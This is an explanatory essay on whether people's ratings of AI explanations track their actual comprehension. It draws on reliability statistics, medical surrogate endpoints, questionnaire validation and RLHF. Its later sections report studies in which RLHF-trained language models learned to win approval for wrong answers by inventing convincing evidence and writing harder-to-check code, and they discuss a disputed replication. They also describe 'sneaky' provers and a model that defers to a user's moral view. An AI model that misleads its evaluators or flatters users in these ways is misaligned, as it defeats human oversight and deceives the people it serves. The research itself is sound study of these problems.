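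The selection process is more direct evidence against the ratings. Before the experiment, experts read the top-scoring quarter of the explanations. For the step in which people divide the suspects into two groups, the experts chose an explanation that described the strategy correctly. Other high-scoring explanations had ignored the structure of the circuit, so without the experts, the researchers might have taught people something false.

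Ai and colleagues did find a difference after dividing participants by their score on the first question. Among the 56 who scored well on it, those given the experts' explanations did about one standard deviation better on the circuits than either those given the language models' explanations or those given none. The language models' explanations were longer and more elaborate, and the researchers think that reading them took more effort than it saved. That is plausible, but the two kinds of explanation differed in more than length, and each of the three groups had only about 19 people who had scored well on the first question. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. A follow-up could shorten the language models' explanations without changing the strategy they teach, have learners rate both versions before the test, and check whether they learn more from the version they rate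 higher.

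## How to check that a rating stands in for comprehension

A developer who has both ratings and comprehension test results for the same explanations can use the test results. Ratings save money only if the developer can later use them without the test, which requires evidence that the explanations people understand best will keep getting the highest ratings. No single result is enough, because raters may agree about an explanation that none of them understood, and ratings that match the test results for one set of explanations may not match them for the next.

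### Agreement between raters

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result across raters or occasions. Validity is how well it measures what its users want it to measure. Reliability comes first, because a mostly random rating can't track anything.

Suppose two raters each label 100 explanations "clear" or "unclear". They both say "clear" for 45 and both say "unclear" for 35. They disagree on the remaining 20, and each rater is the one saying "clear" in 10 of them. They agree 80% of the time, but some of that would happen by luck. Each rater says "clear" for 55 explanations, so two people labelling at random at that rate would both say "clear" 30.25% of the time (.55 × .55) and both say "unclear" 20.25% of the time (.45 × .45). Chance agreement is therefore .505. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the raters covered:

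kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (.80 − .505) / (1 − .505), or about .60. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if one label is much more common than the other. Suppose both raters said "clear" for 85 of 100 explanations, both said "unclear" for 5, and they disagreed on the other 10, with each rater saying "clear" for 5 of them. They would agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only .44.

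Krippendorff's alpha does the same job when there are more than two raters, when some ratings are missing, or when the labels have an order:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It is also about .60 in the first example. On a five-step scale, researchers often weight each disagreement by its squared distance, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

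Neither statistic shows that anyone understood the explanations. If both raters called every explanation over fifty words "clear" and every shorter one "unclear", they would agree on all 100, and kappa would be 1. Adding raters doesn't solve this. If any two raters' scores correlate at .40, the average of ten raters has a reliability of about .87, because averaging cancels out individual quirks but keeps any preference for long explanations that the raters share.

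Low agreement between raters isn't always a fault either. An accountant and a first-time borrower can truthfully give different answers to "Do you understand this?" A more useful check for such a question is whether the same person answers consistently on another day or across several similar statements.

### Correlation with a test

The next check is whether people who rate an explanation higher also score higher on a comprehension test. To remove the effect of random error, researchers rearrange the formula applied earlier to the plausibility ratings:

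corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the test)

If the observed correlation is .30 and the reliability is .80 for the ratings and .60 for the test, the corrected correlation is .30 / √(.80 × .60), or about .43.

That figure is for ratings without error, and real ratings always contain some. A developer who will use the ratings as they are, but cares about comprehension rather than test scores, should correct only for the noise in the test, which gives .30 / √.60, or about .39.

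The correction also magnifies uncertainty. With 100 people, an observed correlation of .30 is compatible with true values from about .11 to .47. Correcting for both reliabilities widens that range to .16 to .68. Even this assumes the reliabilities are exactly right, when they are usually estimates too. On a test where nearly everyone guesses, reliability is close to zero and the corrected correlation means very little.

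### Readers and formats

A developer can choose the worst explanation even when ratings correlate positively with comprehension. Suppose a bank explains its model's decisions with a table, a chart or a letter, and three people read each. Each cell below gives a reader's rating, followed by the share of the model's decisions that the reader predicted correctly.

| Format | Low rater | Middle rater | High rater | Mean rating | Mean accuracy |
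|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 2.0; .65 | 3.0; .75 | 4.0; .85 | 3.0 | .75 |
| Chart | 2.5; .55 | 3.5; .65 | 4.5; .75 | 3.5 | .65 |
| Letter | 3.0; .45 | 4.0; .55 | 5.0; .65 | 4.0 | .55 |

Within each format, people who gave higher ratings also predicted more accurately, but the format with the highest mean rating had the lowest mean accuracy. This could happen if people who are comfortable with numbers find every format easier and also predict better, while nearly everyone finds the letter more pleasant than the table.

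Only the mean scores for each format matter when choosing between formats. A bank that went by ratings would send the letter, and its readers' accuracy would be 20 percentage points lower than with the table. The relationship between ratings and accuracy across individual readers is useful for other purposes, such as deciding which customers to phone with extra help.

The correlation across all nine readers is +.32. It mixes the two levels and hides the reversal, so it looks like mild support for the ratings. A pooled correlation alone doesn't show whether ratings can be used to choose between formats.

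Testing whether ratings and accuracy rank formats the same way requires more formats than most studies include. Five formats can appear in 120 different orders. If ratings had nothing to do with accuracy, the two rankings would match perfectly or be exactly reversed in 2 of the 120, a probability of 1.7%. If one pair of neighbours swaps places, the rank correlation is .9, but a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, occurs in 10 of the 120 orders, or 8.3%. With five formats, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal reaches the usual two-sided 5% level, and with four formats, no result does. With six formats, the rankings can differ by two separate swaps of neighbours and still reach that level (24 orders out of 720, or 3.3%).

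In the study by Lim and colleagues, for example, the ranking of the six reasoning formats by ease of understanding correlates at about .49 with their ranking by errors located, well below that standard.

### Surrogate endpoints

The checks so far concern existing explanations, but a developer usually wants to know whether a rewrite that raises the rating also raises comprehension. Medical researchers have studied a similar question for decades. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead of the outcome that patients care about, because it is quicker or cheaper to measure. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour shrinkage for survival. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the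 field and the definition.

A treatment can improve a surrogate that goes along with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, illustrate this "surrogate paradox" with a heart drug. Patients with more ventricular arrhythmias, which are irregular heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, were more likely to die of heart problems. The drug reduced the arrhythmias and won approval, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death.

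No published study seems to use this framework to validate ratings of AI explanations, so the comparison is an analogy, not an established method. The closest work is about scores for language-model systems in general. Still, the three causes of the paradox that Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list all have plausible counterparts in ratings of AI explanations.

A treatment can harm patients through a mechanism unrelated to the surrogate measure, and rewording an explanation can similarly reduce comprehension without lowering its rating. Suppose the bank replaces "Debt payments are 46% of income; the limit is 40%" with "You owe too much for what you earn." The new sentence is easier to read, which should raise the rating and would normally help comprehension, but it omits the figures readers need to predict the next decision.

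Ratings and comprehension can also share a cause. If people who are good with numbers rate explanations highly and predict well, the two measures will correlate, but friendlier wording could raise ratings without making anyone better with numbers. A change to an explanation can also affect ratings in some people and comprehension in others. For example, a chart might please many novices, who misread it, and annoy a few experts, who learn from it.

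### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal standard for a surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, sets it out, a test for any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The main requirement is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. In simplified notation:

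P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they had must not help us predict their outcome any better. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists three further conditions: the treatment affects the outcome, the treatment affects the surrogate, and the outcome depends on the surrogate.

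For explanations, the treatment is the version someone reads, the surrogate is their rating, and the outcome is their test score. The criterion requires that people who give the same rating do equally well on the test, whichever version they read. The bank's three formats fail this criterion because the reader who gave the table a 4 predicted 85% of decisions correctly, while the reader who gave the letter a 4 predicted only 55%.

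Manyara and colleagues call Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. One difficulty, which Shafie Khorassani and colleagues explain, is that the surrogate comes after the treatment, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. People who give a dense table a 4 may be better with figures than people who give a friendly letter a 4, and that difference could explain part of the 30-point gap. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a rating is safe to use, either. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that the paradox can occur even when a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion and several later ones. It adds that people often mistakenly believe a strong association is enough to make a surrogate valid.

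### Many rewrites

Medical statisticians now prefer to look at many trials together. Manyara and colleagues ask for evidence that patients who do better on the surrogate have better outcomes, and that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. Based on 123 trials with 613,815 participants, blood pressure meets the second requirement for blood-pressure drugs. Many other surrogates do much worse. In a review of cancer trials that Manyara and colleagues cite, the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on survival was .7 or less for 52% of surrogates and reached .85 for only 23%.

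For explanations, each "trial" would test one rewrite. The developer randomly assigns people to the old or the new version, then records how much the rewrite changed the average rating and the average accuracy. After enough rewrites, the developer can work out how well changes in ratings predict changes in accuracy.

Suppose the bank has tested many rewrites. On average they raised the rating by 0.5 points and accuracy by 2 percentage points. The standard deviations of these effects were 0.5 points and 5 percentage points, and the effects correlated at .8. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a method for estimating the risk of harm from figures like these, assuming that the effects follow a normal distribution. For a new rewrite that raises the rating by *s* points:

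expected change in accuracy = 2 + .8 × (5 / 0.5) × (*s* − 0.5)

standard deviation around that expectation = 5 × √(1 − .8²) = 3

If the rewrite raises the rating by 0.3 points, the expected gain in accuracy is 0.4 percentage points, and there is a 45% chance that comprehension falls. If it raises the rating by a full point, the expected gain is 6 percentage points, and the chance that comprehension falls is about 2%. The rating must rise by about 0.87 points to bring that chance below 5%. A small improvement in the rating is therefore very weak evidence that comprehension improved, even with a correlation that most medical surrogates don't reach.

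These figures assume that the new rewrite resembles the old ones. If earlier rewrites mostly clarified the text and the new one mostly makes it warmer, the old relationship may not apply. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes a related point about automatic scores for language-model systems, which is that errors shared equally by both versions change the size of the measured difference but not its direction, while errors that differ between versions can reverse it.

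The same arithmetic applies to readers who report whether they understood. Suppose 70% of readers understand the table and 50% understand the letter. With either format, 80% of those who understand say they do, and so do 20% of those who don't. Then 62% of table readers and 50% of letter readers say they understand. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the table still ranks higher. Now suppose the letter is so reassuring that half of the readers who don't understand it say they do. The letter's figure rises to 65%, above the table's 62%.

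### How researchers build and test rating scales

Many studies use a published questionnaire instead of inventing a question, and some describe it as validated. The meaning of "validated" depends on which of these checks somebody has done.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They drew up nine statements from the psychological literature, such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." They asked people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and 35 replied. They dropped one, about irrelevant details, because many respondents found it confusing.

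The remaining statements had a Cronbach's alpha of .86. This statistic measures how strongly people's answers to the different statements on a scale correlate, with 1 as the maximum, and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. Hoffman and colleagues report the value before any reader had rated an explanation, so it seems to come from respondents' opinions of the statements. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports a value of .746 from a later experiment that did use the scale on explanations.

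Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale separated good explanations from bad ones by asking eight volunteers to rate explanations of things like cruise control and hurricane forecasting. Experts had written the good explanations. The researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations scored about one and a half standard deviations higher, but with eight people the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* < .08).

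The team concluded that the scale was valid, and *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) lists the scale's validity as tested in pilot studies. Eight volunteers and some deliberately bad explanations are weak evidence, so Baer and colleagues were fairer in calling the scale unvalidated. The scale isn't meant to measure comprehension, so a larger study of the same kind wouldn't settle whether it does. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, and they recommend separate methods for testing what users know.

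A scale with a more specific name doesn't necessarily measure something more specific. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people used six short scales to compare two kinds of explanation for a system that detects fake reviews. Each scale was internally consistent, but the scores for satisfaction and understandability correlated at about .99, so the second scale added almost nothing to the first. The researchers kept the two scales separate because earlier work treats satisfaction and understandability as different ideas.

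### A scale for predictability

A more recent scale measures something much closer to comprehension, and its developers tested it far more thoroughly. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) designed the scale in *Perceived System Predictability* to measure how well people feel they can predict a system. They interviewed 40 online workers about what understanding and predicting an AI meant to them, then wrote 60 statements. Six experts removed the irrelevant and unclear ones. Another 25 people restated the remaining statements in their own words and explained their answers, which exposed further problems and left twelve. After a study with 200 participants, they kept six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

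In that study, participants saw examples from an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. The five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. Cronbach's alpha for the six statements was .961, and the version people saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their scores. The scores therefore reflected real differences in how predictable the system was.

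Schuff and colleagues then tried it on a working program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. Another 200 people studied 20 of its decisions, half of them wrong. Some saw heatmaps, some saw bar charts and some saw no explanation. The program was simple enough that the explanations were faithful. Participants then predicted the program's decisions on new sentences and answered the questionnaire.

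The correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was .05. With 200 people, the true value could be anywhere from about −.09 to .19, so a strong straight-line relationship is very unlikely. Schuff and colleagues write in their abstract that the scale "predicts correctness", but they are referring to a more complex model that allows for curved relationships and adjusts for trust and other factors. In that model, people who rated predictability higher did moderately better, and people who trusted the program more did worse. Because perceived predictability and trust rise together (.558), these two relationships could largely cancel each other out in the simple correlation. A developer who collects only the predictability rating can't adjust for trust.

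Heatmaps got higher predictability ratings than bar charts, although both displayed the same numbers. The researchers found no effect of format on how often people predicted correctly. Heatmaps also got lower trust ratings, so a developer would choose heatmaps based on the predictability ratings but bar charts based on the trust ratings.

### Other readers, tasks and explanations

The two experiments by Schuff and colleagues also show that a rating can reflect comprehension in one setting but not in another. In the experiment with imaginary shapes, people noticed when the system was inconsistent. In the one with restaurant reviews, the researchers added random noise to the program for two groups of 25. People predicted the noisy versions less accurately, but their ratings of the program's predictability did not clearly drop.

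Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, which made the program seem familiar. But the program didn't handle contractions properly, so it labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. People have no such prior opinion about whether a blue circle belongs in class A. This explanation fits the results, though the noisy groups may have been too small to reveal a modest drop. If it is right, ratings are least reliable in familiar domains, which include most of the decisions that banks, doctors and employers have to explain.

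Manyara and colleagues give the same warning about medicine, where a surrogate that works for one treatment, disease or group of patients may fail for another. Blood pressure is a well-supported surrogate for drug treatments, but they note that a trial of a procedure on the kidney's nerves would need its own evidence.

Statements on a rating scale can also mean something different to a new group of readers. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated a ten-item scale of explanation quality into Italian and removed one item that failed their content check. Checking content is a sensible first step with any new group, but it only establishes that the items suit that group. Researchers still need to test whether the group's ratings track comprehension.

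A developer doesn't have to repeat the full validation for every change. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a way to reduce the work when validating automatic scores of language-model outputs. They score every output automatically, collect a measure that is harder to obtain for a small sample, and use that sample to convert the scores into the harder measure. For each new system, they use another small sample to check whether the conversion still holds. In a test on 4,961 prompts and five systems, they collected the harder measure for only 5% of the cases and put pairs of systems in the right order 99% of the time. The check also detected a system designed to fool the scores. They weren't measuring comprehension, and a comprehension test is noisier and harder to run than a second score on the same text. But a bank could use the same approach and test a few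 dozen readers whenever it changes the kind of explanation it sends.

### A minimal validation study

If the bank wants to choose future versions of its explanation by rating alone, it should first write six versions that are likely to rank differently on ratings than on comprehension. Mild variations on the same text would reveal very little. The six could include the plain rule, the same rule with a paragraph about careful review, the rule without the 40% limit, a placebic version, and a chart. Each version goes to a separate group, and a seventh group gets no explanation, as a baseline.

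The bank assigns each person to one group at random. Everyone studies the same ten applications with the model's decisions. The six groups that see explanations then rate them, using the same question the bank plans to use later. They do this before the test so that it can't influence their ratings. Everyone then predicts the model's decisions on twenty new applications, without explanations or feedback. The model should be wrong on half of these, as in Hase and Bansal's tests.

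The number of people depends on how much scores vary and on the smallest difference that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups at the two-sided 5% level:

people per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation of scores / smallest difference that matters)²

Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of .173. With 50 people per group, this would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points with a one-sided test. The actual standard deviation with correct heatmaps was .237. If the bank uses the larger figure and wants to detect a difference of 10 points, or two questions out of twenty, it needs about 90 people per group and 630 in total. Paying each person £3, as Baer and colleagues did, would cost £1,890 plus the recruitment platform's fees. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about four times as many people.

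Detecting a correlation of .30 between ratings and scores among people who read the same version takes about 85 people, so ninety per version are also just enough for that. A correlation of .20 takes about 194, so the bank should combine the six groups after subtracting each group's average rating and score. Otherwise, differences between versions would again be mixed with differences between people who read the same version.

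To check whether ratings can guide the choice between versions, the bank should compare every pair of versions. With 90 people per group, the difference in accuracy between two versions has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. One clear case in which the higher-rated version leads to much worse predictions is enough to show that choosing by ratings alone isn't safe. Finding no such case is weaker evidence, because six versions can't cover everything the bank might write later. The bank should decide in advance what would count as a failure, then repeat the study with new versions and different readers.

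If the bank has only one choice to make, it should skip the validation, test the two candidates on 180 people and use the one that leads to better predictions. If it plans to train a model on the ratings, a successful validation may stop holding, because the model could learn to raise the ratings in ways that none of the six versions did.

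## Training a model on preferred explanations

The bank could train a language model to write the explanations people prefer, instead of choosing among six versions. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects raters' choices between pairs of outputs and fits a reward model to predict which output raters would choose. The developer then trains the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

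### From choices to a trained model

Suppose the bank's raters respond to two qualities, each on a scale from 0 to 5: how easy an explanation is to read, and how much information it gives about the model's decisions. Ease counts twice as much:

reward = ease + ½ × information

Explanation A is "You owe too much for what you earn." It has an ease of 4 and an information score of 1, so its reward is 4.5. Explanation B gives the 40% limit, the applicant's own percentage and the bank's way of counting debts. It has an ease of 2 and an information score of 4, so its reward is 4.0.

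Raters don't all make the same choice, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, allows for this:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, so raters choose A about 62% of the time, although B teaches readers more. They would choose A 50% of the time if the rewards were equal, and 88% of the time if A's were 2 higher. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every reward would not change them.

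The bank sees the choices but not the rewards, so it has to work backwards. The reward model gives each explanation a score, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, it tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −ln(predicted chance of the choice that the rater made)

When the reward model scores A at 4.5 and B at 4.0, each choice of A adds 0.47 to the loss and each choice of B adds 0.97. It takes many pairs to show why raters prefer A. When two explanations are equally informative, raters choose the one that is a point easier 73% of the time. When two are equally easy, they choose the one that is a point more informative 62% of the time. From enough such pairs, the reward model can recover the weights of 1 for ease and ½ for informativeness. It then predicts raters' choices as well as any model could, and it still scores A above B.

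In the last step, the language model writes explanations, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving far from the original model. With the standard penalty, the ideal result is:

new probability of an explanation ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often. If β is 1, the trained model writes A 62% of the time, just as often as raters chose it. If β is 0.1, it writes A more than 99% of the time, so applicants would almost never see B, even though raters chose it in 38% of comparisons.

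### How a valid rating loses its validity

Suppose the bank checked its ratings on four explanations from the original model, and training then made each one two points easier without changing the information.

| Explanation | Information | Ease before | Reward before | Ease after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
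| Fourth | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

Before training, reward and information correlate at .89, and each extra point of reward goes with 0.8 more points of information. Training raises the average reward from 3 to 5, but average information stays at 2. It would have risen to 3.6 if the earlier relationship had held.

To detect the problem, the bank would have to compare the old and new explanations on a comprehension test. Repeating the correlation check on the new explanations wouldn't reveal it, because every reward rose by the same amount, so the correlation would still be .89.

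Training can also make explanations less informative, because replacing a point of information with a point of ease raises the reward by half a point. If the fourth explanation's ease rose from 3 to 5 and its information fell from 3 to 1, its reward would rise from 4.5 to 5.5. Raters would choose the new version over the original 73% of the time.

The raters in this example value information and aren't careless. If they gave information a weight of 2 instead of ½, the swap would lower the reward, and training would discourage it. The outcome therefore depends on what real raters favour when they choose.

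### What preference data encode

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, looked for the qualities behind people's choices in two public collections. They kept 1,367 mathematics and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two language models and pick the better response. They also kept 80 of the test questions in MT Bench.

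Three language models each scored the responses on twelve attributes, such as correctness, completeness, grammar and repetition. The paper's three lead authors also scored a random sample by hand. The researchers trained a program to predict people's choices from the attributes. They then used SHAP, a feature-attribution method, to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

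Pairing each of the two collections with each of the four sets of scores gave eight rankings of the attributes. Correctness was in the top five in all eight rankings, completeness in seven, plausibility in five (including all four for Chatbot Arena), and faithfulness in only one.

A model trained on such choices would therefore get some reward for being right on mathematics and logic. But people who ask a maths question mainly want the right answer, so their choices are little evidence of whether a reader could predict the model's behaviour, and none of the twelve attributes measures this.

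The finer details are less certain. More informative rationales were less likely to win in two of the MT Bench rankings but more likely to win in two others, and eighty questions may be too few to settle whether informativeness helps. SHAP also describes what the prediction program relied on, which can differ from what influenced people's choices. If correct rationales also tend to be plausible, the program may rely on one of these attributes to predict a choice that depended on the other.

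An older study, *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), directly varied how assertive language models' outputs were and found that people noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. It also reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes outputs more assertive. Raters can therefore intend to reward correctness but end up rewarding only the correctness they perceive.

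### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training widens this gap. They distinguished the true reward (whether an output was correct), the human reward (whether evaluators with limited time judged it correct) and the training reward (an automatic stand-in for the evaluators).

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answer. The researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena choices. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, far too long for most people to read in that time.

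In the other task, a model wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. In a pilot, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the model was rewarded in training when a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Change in approval of all outputs |
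|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The abstract says that wrongful approvals rose by "24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS, but these are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases.

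After training, the QuALITY model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Incorrect programs became harder to read and more often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers trained on correctness itself, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward, rather than training in general, seems to be responsible.

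The programming result also shows that a reward can correlate well with human judgements without reliably tracking correctness. The automatic reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at .59, almost as closely as two evaluators' judgements correlated with each other (.63). But the evaluators' judgements correlated only imperfectly with correctness, and a reward that closely matches them will also fail to penalise the mistakes they miss.

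### A failed replication

Later work casts doubt on the QuALITY results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll were trying to build on the experiment when they found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short during training that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models didn't get the passages at all. The language model therefore couldn't learn to be right, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for being right, so training could improve nearly nothing except how persuasive the arguments were.

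It is as if the bank's model could see only the first line of each application, and its raters had to judge the letters without seeing any application. The raters would prefer better-sounding letters, but we would learlittle from this about what happens when the model and the raters can both see the full applications.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They provided the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could handle them, and had it reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose along with the automatic reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup accuracy had stayed near 50%.

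Their explanation of the original result is less well supported. They write that the missing information was "entirely" responsible for the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. But when they went back to the shortened passages and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern still didn't return. The full passages clearly account for the gain in accuracy, but the original pattern may have disappeared because of the new language model, the added reasoning or another small fix.

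Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the study with human evaluators. A model with 72% accuracy is still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers could have become more convincing even as they became rarer. The researchers accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how strongly the study shows it.

Wen's team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second point reasonably describes some rating work. However, the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation, so readers could not judge how far the result applied.

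The programming result has held up somewhat better. The experiment's code also cut off the text of about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, and nobody has rerun the programming part with them fixed.

Together, the two studies suggest that the danger depends on what the reward can detect. Giving correct answers was a good way to raise the reward in the rerun but was hardly possible in the original. A bank that trains on raters' preferences is closer to the original setup if its raters never see how the model decides other applications, because they can't tell an informative explanation from one that only seems informative.

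### Rewarding what people can check

One alternative is to reward explanations for being easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, training language models on school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earns reward when the verifier accepts its solutions, which must be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

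An ordinary reward model stays the same while the language model adapts to its weaknesses. In prover–verifier training, the verifier learns in each round from the tricks that worked in the previous one. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, which shows that training can also make wrong solutions more convincing when that is the goal.

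This method needs problems with known answers, and it trains a model to write explanations that reveal errors. Such explanations would help a loan officer who has to catch a wrong percentage, but they would be less useful to an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model would decide if her debts were smaller.

### Rewarding what people can predict

For the applicant, a better reward is whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, didn't train any models, but they proposed a measure that developers could use for this:

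normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts 80% of decisions correctly without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%.

They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For each pair, a model decided the first case and explained its decision, and five other language models predicted its decision on the second. Explanations from all 18 models made the predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the possible gain.

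Nobody had trained the models behind these explanations with this measure, so the result is encouraging, but it is an average. After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models with published figures. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women on the other path, GPT-5.2 had the car swerve.

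Much of the gain may not come from a model's special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had made the same decision. The substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from the original explanations, depending on the family. The remaining difference was consistent across the five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of self-knowledge. But most of the information that helped the predictors could also come from another model that gave sensible reasons for the same decision.

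If the normalised gain were used as a training reward, a model could raise it by becoming harder to predict without an explanation. If readers' accuracy without explanations fell from 80% to 60% and their accuracy with them stayed at 86%, the gain would rise from 30% to 65%, though even with explanations readers would predict the model no better than before.

### Training on predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning traces that make their answers easier to predict. A language model answers a question and writes a reasoning trace. A second language model, the simulator, stands in for a human reader. It reads the trace and predicts the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. Training makes traces more likely if they lead to correct predictions and less likely if they don't.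 The first model also rewrites each failed trace up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly, and is then trained on the successful rewrites.

In one setting, the researchers planted a cue in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X," and the changed version left it out. To predict correctly, the simulator had to work out from the trace whether the cue had changed the answer. Hase and Potts scored this with the G-mean:

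G-mean = √(share of changed answers detected × share of unchanged answers recognised)

The G-mean is stricter than accuracy when cues rarely change answers. Suppose a cue changes one answer in five, and a simulator detects 12% of the changed answers and recognises 97% of the unchanged ones. Its accuracy is 80%, but its G-mean is 34%.

Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of changed answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%.

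One question was about a woman who ate the last doughnut after her husband had said he was saving it. The user added that they didn't think this was morally unacceptable. Before training, the model agreed and justified its answer by calling the matter minor. After training, it wrote that it would normally have found the act unacceptable but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still gave the user's preferred answer, but its explanation now showed that it was deferring to the user.

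Simulators' accuracy rose much less, by about 2 points, when the changed questions were more varied, for instance asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, and so easier to predict. Simulators that saw only the model's first answer improved too, so the gain wasn't due to better reasoning traces.

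On the other two datasets, the traces became slightly more useful. The advantage of seeing the trace grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3.0 on the other.

The models' learning was also narrow. Skill with planted cues didn't carry over to the varied questions, or vice versa. Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues that recommended an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that warned against one. The gains did extend to new cues that recommended an answer, so the models had done more than memorise a few confessions.

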